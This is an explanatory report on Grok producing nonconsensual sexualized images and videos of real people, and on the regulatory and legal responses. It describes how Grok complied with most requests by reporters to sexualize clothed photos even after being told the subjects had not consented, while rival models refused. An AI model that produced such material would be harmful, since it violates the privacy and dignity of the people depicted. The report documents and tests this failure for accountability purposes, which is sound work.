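AI Forensics reported that people could use Grok's own website and app to make far more explicit material than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. A reporter for The Verge tested the new limits on photos of himself and found that Grok would still undress men, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

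Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the most systematic test. Nine reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked the Grok chatbot to show the subjects in sexualized or humiliating poses. They told it that the subjects had not agreed. Grok produced the images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, according to the full report carried by the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

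That is a drop from 82% to 67%, which could be due to chance with so few prompts. xAI did not tell Reuters whether it had changed anything between the two rounds. In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had also warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so AI companies could already build models that refused them.

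The reporters tested still images and did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. Their results show that Grok's limits on editing photos were weak in January, but not how Video 1.5 would respond to the same photos.

### What is known about video

There is much less evidence about video. On January 19, AI Forensics was still finding material made with Grok Imagine that appeared to show minors, and it reported these cases to French regulators. It called the material "media", which can mean images or video. The previous video model launched two weeks later, and eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* noted that a more powerful tool raised new questions about moderation.

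In June, Wired found that Grok's website was hosting dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American elected official, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that the material included explicit Grok Imagine videos.

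Those reports came out on June 12, between the preview of Video 1.5 and its regular release. Video 1.5 Fast reached the apps only on June 16, so the hosted videos were almost certainly made with earlier versions. The reports show that xAI had not cleared such material from its website five months after promising restrictions.

The lack of incidents attributed to Video 1.5 is only weak evidence that its safeguards work. Someone who finds an abusive clip usually can't tell which version of a model produced it. Neither reporters nor researchers appear to have repeated Reuters' test with the new model.

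### Investigations and lawsuits

On June 11, 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that sexual deepfakes made with Grok and shared on X had violated Canadian privacy law, and that the company's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*).

The European Commission opened an investigation of X on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It had not announced a decision by December 3, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argued that the outcome would show whether the law works. X had published three annual risk reports under the act. None assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

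The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, including the deceptive design of its blue checkmarks. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that in September the US government supported X's court challenge to the fine.

The other cases involve open questions or allegations:

| Case | What it concerns | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK media regulator | Whether X broke online safety law | Opened January 12; under way in early February |
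| California attorney general | Whether the images broke state law | Investigation reported in January |
| Class action in a California federal court | Manipulated images, including of apparent minors | Filed in March |
| French prosecutors | Whether Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value | Suspicion reported in March |
| US lawsuit | Whether xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material | Allegation reported in September |

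Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* found that X had since rewritten its British terms. Most of the changes aimed to keep children from seeing sensitive content, which does little to protect children whose photos other people alter.

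SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reported the California investigation. Vergnolle cites the reports used for the last two rows of the table, and a complaint that accuses xAI of lacking "industry-standard guardrails".

Some governments also threatened in January to suspend X and Grok unless the company removed the feature. By June, SpaceX's stock-market filing had estimated the legal risk at more than €460 million, according to Clubic.

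### Safeguards documented for Video 1.5

The clearest safeguard is the company's acceptable use policy, issued under the name SpaceXSI (2026), which applies equally to consumers, developers and businesses. It bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a real person's likeness to show them in a sexual context. It also bans sexualizing children and deceptively impersonating real people. Users who break the rules can lose their accounts, and the company reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse.

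The current version took effect on August 14, but the rule against nudifying is older. *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), a record from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, includes a copy of the rule from July 12, less than a month after the regular release.

The policy does not explicitly prohibit adult material depicting invented people, so a filter that enforces it has to distinguish real people from invented ones in starting images. This is much harder than detecting nudity because a photorealistic still from an image model can look just like a photograph.

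xAI charges developers for videos that a content safety check blocks after generation, which is the best evidence that a technical filter checks finished clips. xAI also tells developers to keep prompts and source images within its policy, but that does not establish that software screens them before generation. The company has not published the filter's error rates, such as the share of abusive clips it misses.

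Hidden marks are harder to confirm. xAI's usage policy forbids removing "embedded provenance metadata or watermarks", which implies that at least some of the company's output has them. Provenance metadata is attached to a file and records where it came from, while a watermark is in the picture or sound itself. The policy doesn't specify which products add them or in what format, and Cloudflare's page for the preview mentions neither marks nor a filter.

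| Safeguard | Grok website and apps | API |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nudifying real people | Yes | Yes |
| Check on finished videos | Not described for Video 1.5 | Yes, shown by the billing rule |
| Way to report abuse | Menu in Grok, or email | Email |
| Marks in the file | Implied by the policy, no details | Implied by the policy, no details |
| Published safety evaluation | None found | None found |

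The restrictions xAI announced in January applied to the Grok account on X, and the announcement did not extend them to the API. Developers may or may not add further checks in their own products. However, they can use only preset voices as voice references.

*Sora 2*, OpenAI's safety document for its video model, describes metadata in the C2PA industry format on every file, a moving visible watermark on downloads, and internal tools for recognizing the company's own videos. Publishing such a document gives outsiders specific claims to test, though it doesn't make a model safe. xAI does not appear to have published anything comparable for Video 1.5.

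### The EU ban on nudification

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirmed the date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July.

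The AI Act's ban covers the company that provides a system if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The possibility of misuse alone does not make a general video model such as Video 1.5 illegal. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new articles in full. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

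One abusive clip that slips past a filter would probably not be enough to count as "reproducible", while a test in which a model complied with most prompts would be strong evidence. The regulation lists possible safeguards, including refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and ways to report abuse. Safeguards must match the state of the art, and providers must also fix reported weaknesses. Rivals refused Reuters' prompts in January, so xAI would struggle to argue that effective refusals were beyond the state of the art.

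The ban on intimate images would still not cover much of the material from the January scandal. It applies to images of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. It therefore does not cover a picture that puts a real woman in a bikini without her consent, although such a picture may break privacy or other laws, as the Canadian finding shows.

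Animating an image that is already intimate would count as manipulation if the added movement exposed more of the body or changed the nature of a sexual act. Changing only the background or brightness doesn't count.

Deployers, the businesses or people who use a system professionally, break the ban only if they use the system in order to make such material. The AI Act does not treat private users as deployers, so their main legal risk is criminal prosecution.

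Belén Luna Sanz, who campaigns for women's digital rights, objected to the ban's requirement that the victim be identifiable, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

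### Marking and removal

EU law also requires providers to mark AI-generated video, images and sound in a form that software can detect. Systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Video 1.5 came out in June, so it qualified for this grace period, which has just ended. Clips from both the apps and the API should now have these marks in the EU. Fines for missing marks reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

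AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explained in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay did not apply to the separate duty to disclose deepfakes, which covers people who publish them professionally. Marking a sexual deepfake helps people recognize it as fake, but it still harms the person it shows.

California has had similar rules since August 2. They apply to publicly accessible services with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Providers must add hidden marks, offer users a visible label and run a free public tool for detecting AI-generated content. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for Grok in late 2025, far above the threshold.

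The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such material within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so it would not apply to most bikini images either.

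| Rule | AI developer | Platform | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Offer no system made for such material, or prone to it without adequate safeguards | Same duty if it offers the system under its own name | If acting professionally, do not use AI to make such material |
| EU marking rules | Mark output so that software can detect it | Same duty if it offers the system under its own name | If acting professionally, disclose deepfakes |
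| Take It Down Act | No specific duty | Remove reported material within 48 hours | Do not publish intimate images without consent |
| California disclosure rules | Add hidden marks, offer visible ones, provide a detection tool | Further duties to follow | No specific duty |

xAI is in an unusual position because its parent company, SpaceX, owns both the model and X. It has duties in the first two columns of the table, while a rival that only sells an API has most of its duties in the first. A company that builds its own video app on Video 1.5 can become a provider too, and can't assume that xAI's filter is enough to comply.

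### xAI's defense and its critics

X has mainly defended itself by saying that users are responsible for what they make. In early January, its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI can also cite the fall in sexualized images on the Grok account and its explicit ban on nudifying real people. It repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" to detailed questions from Reuters.

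Critics answer that the company made the abuse easy. Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that its guardrails "were removed, or never built" for speed, edginess and market value. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert quoted by IBTimes UK in June, accepted that the company might have made some changes but thought its tools still fell short of the mainstream standard.

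Holding users responsible makes sense when someone deliberately defeats a strong filter. It is much less convincing when the system complied with a request to sexualize a colleague's photo after being told he had not consented. Under the new EU ban, a provider's responsibility similarly depends on whether its safeguards work, and a user's on what they set out to make.
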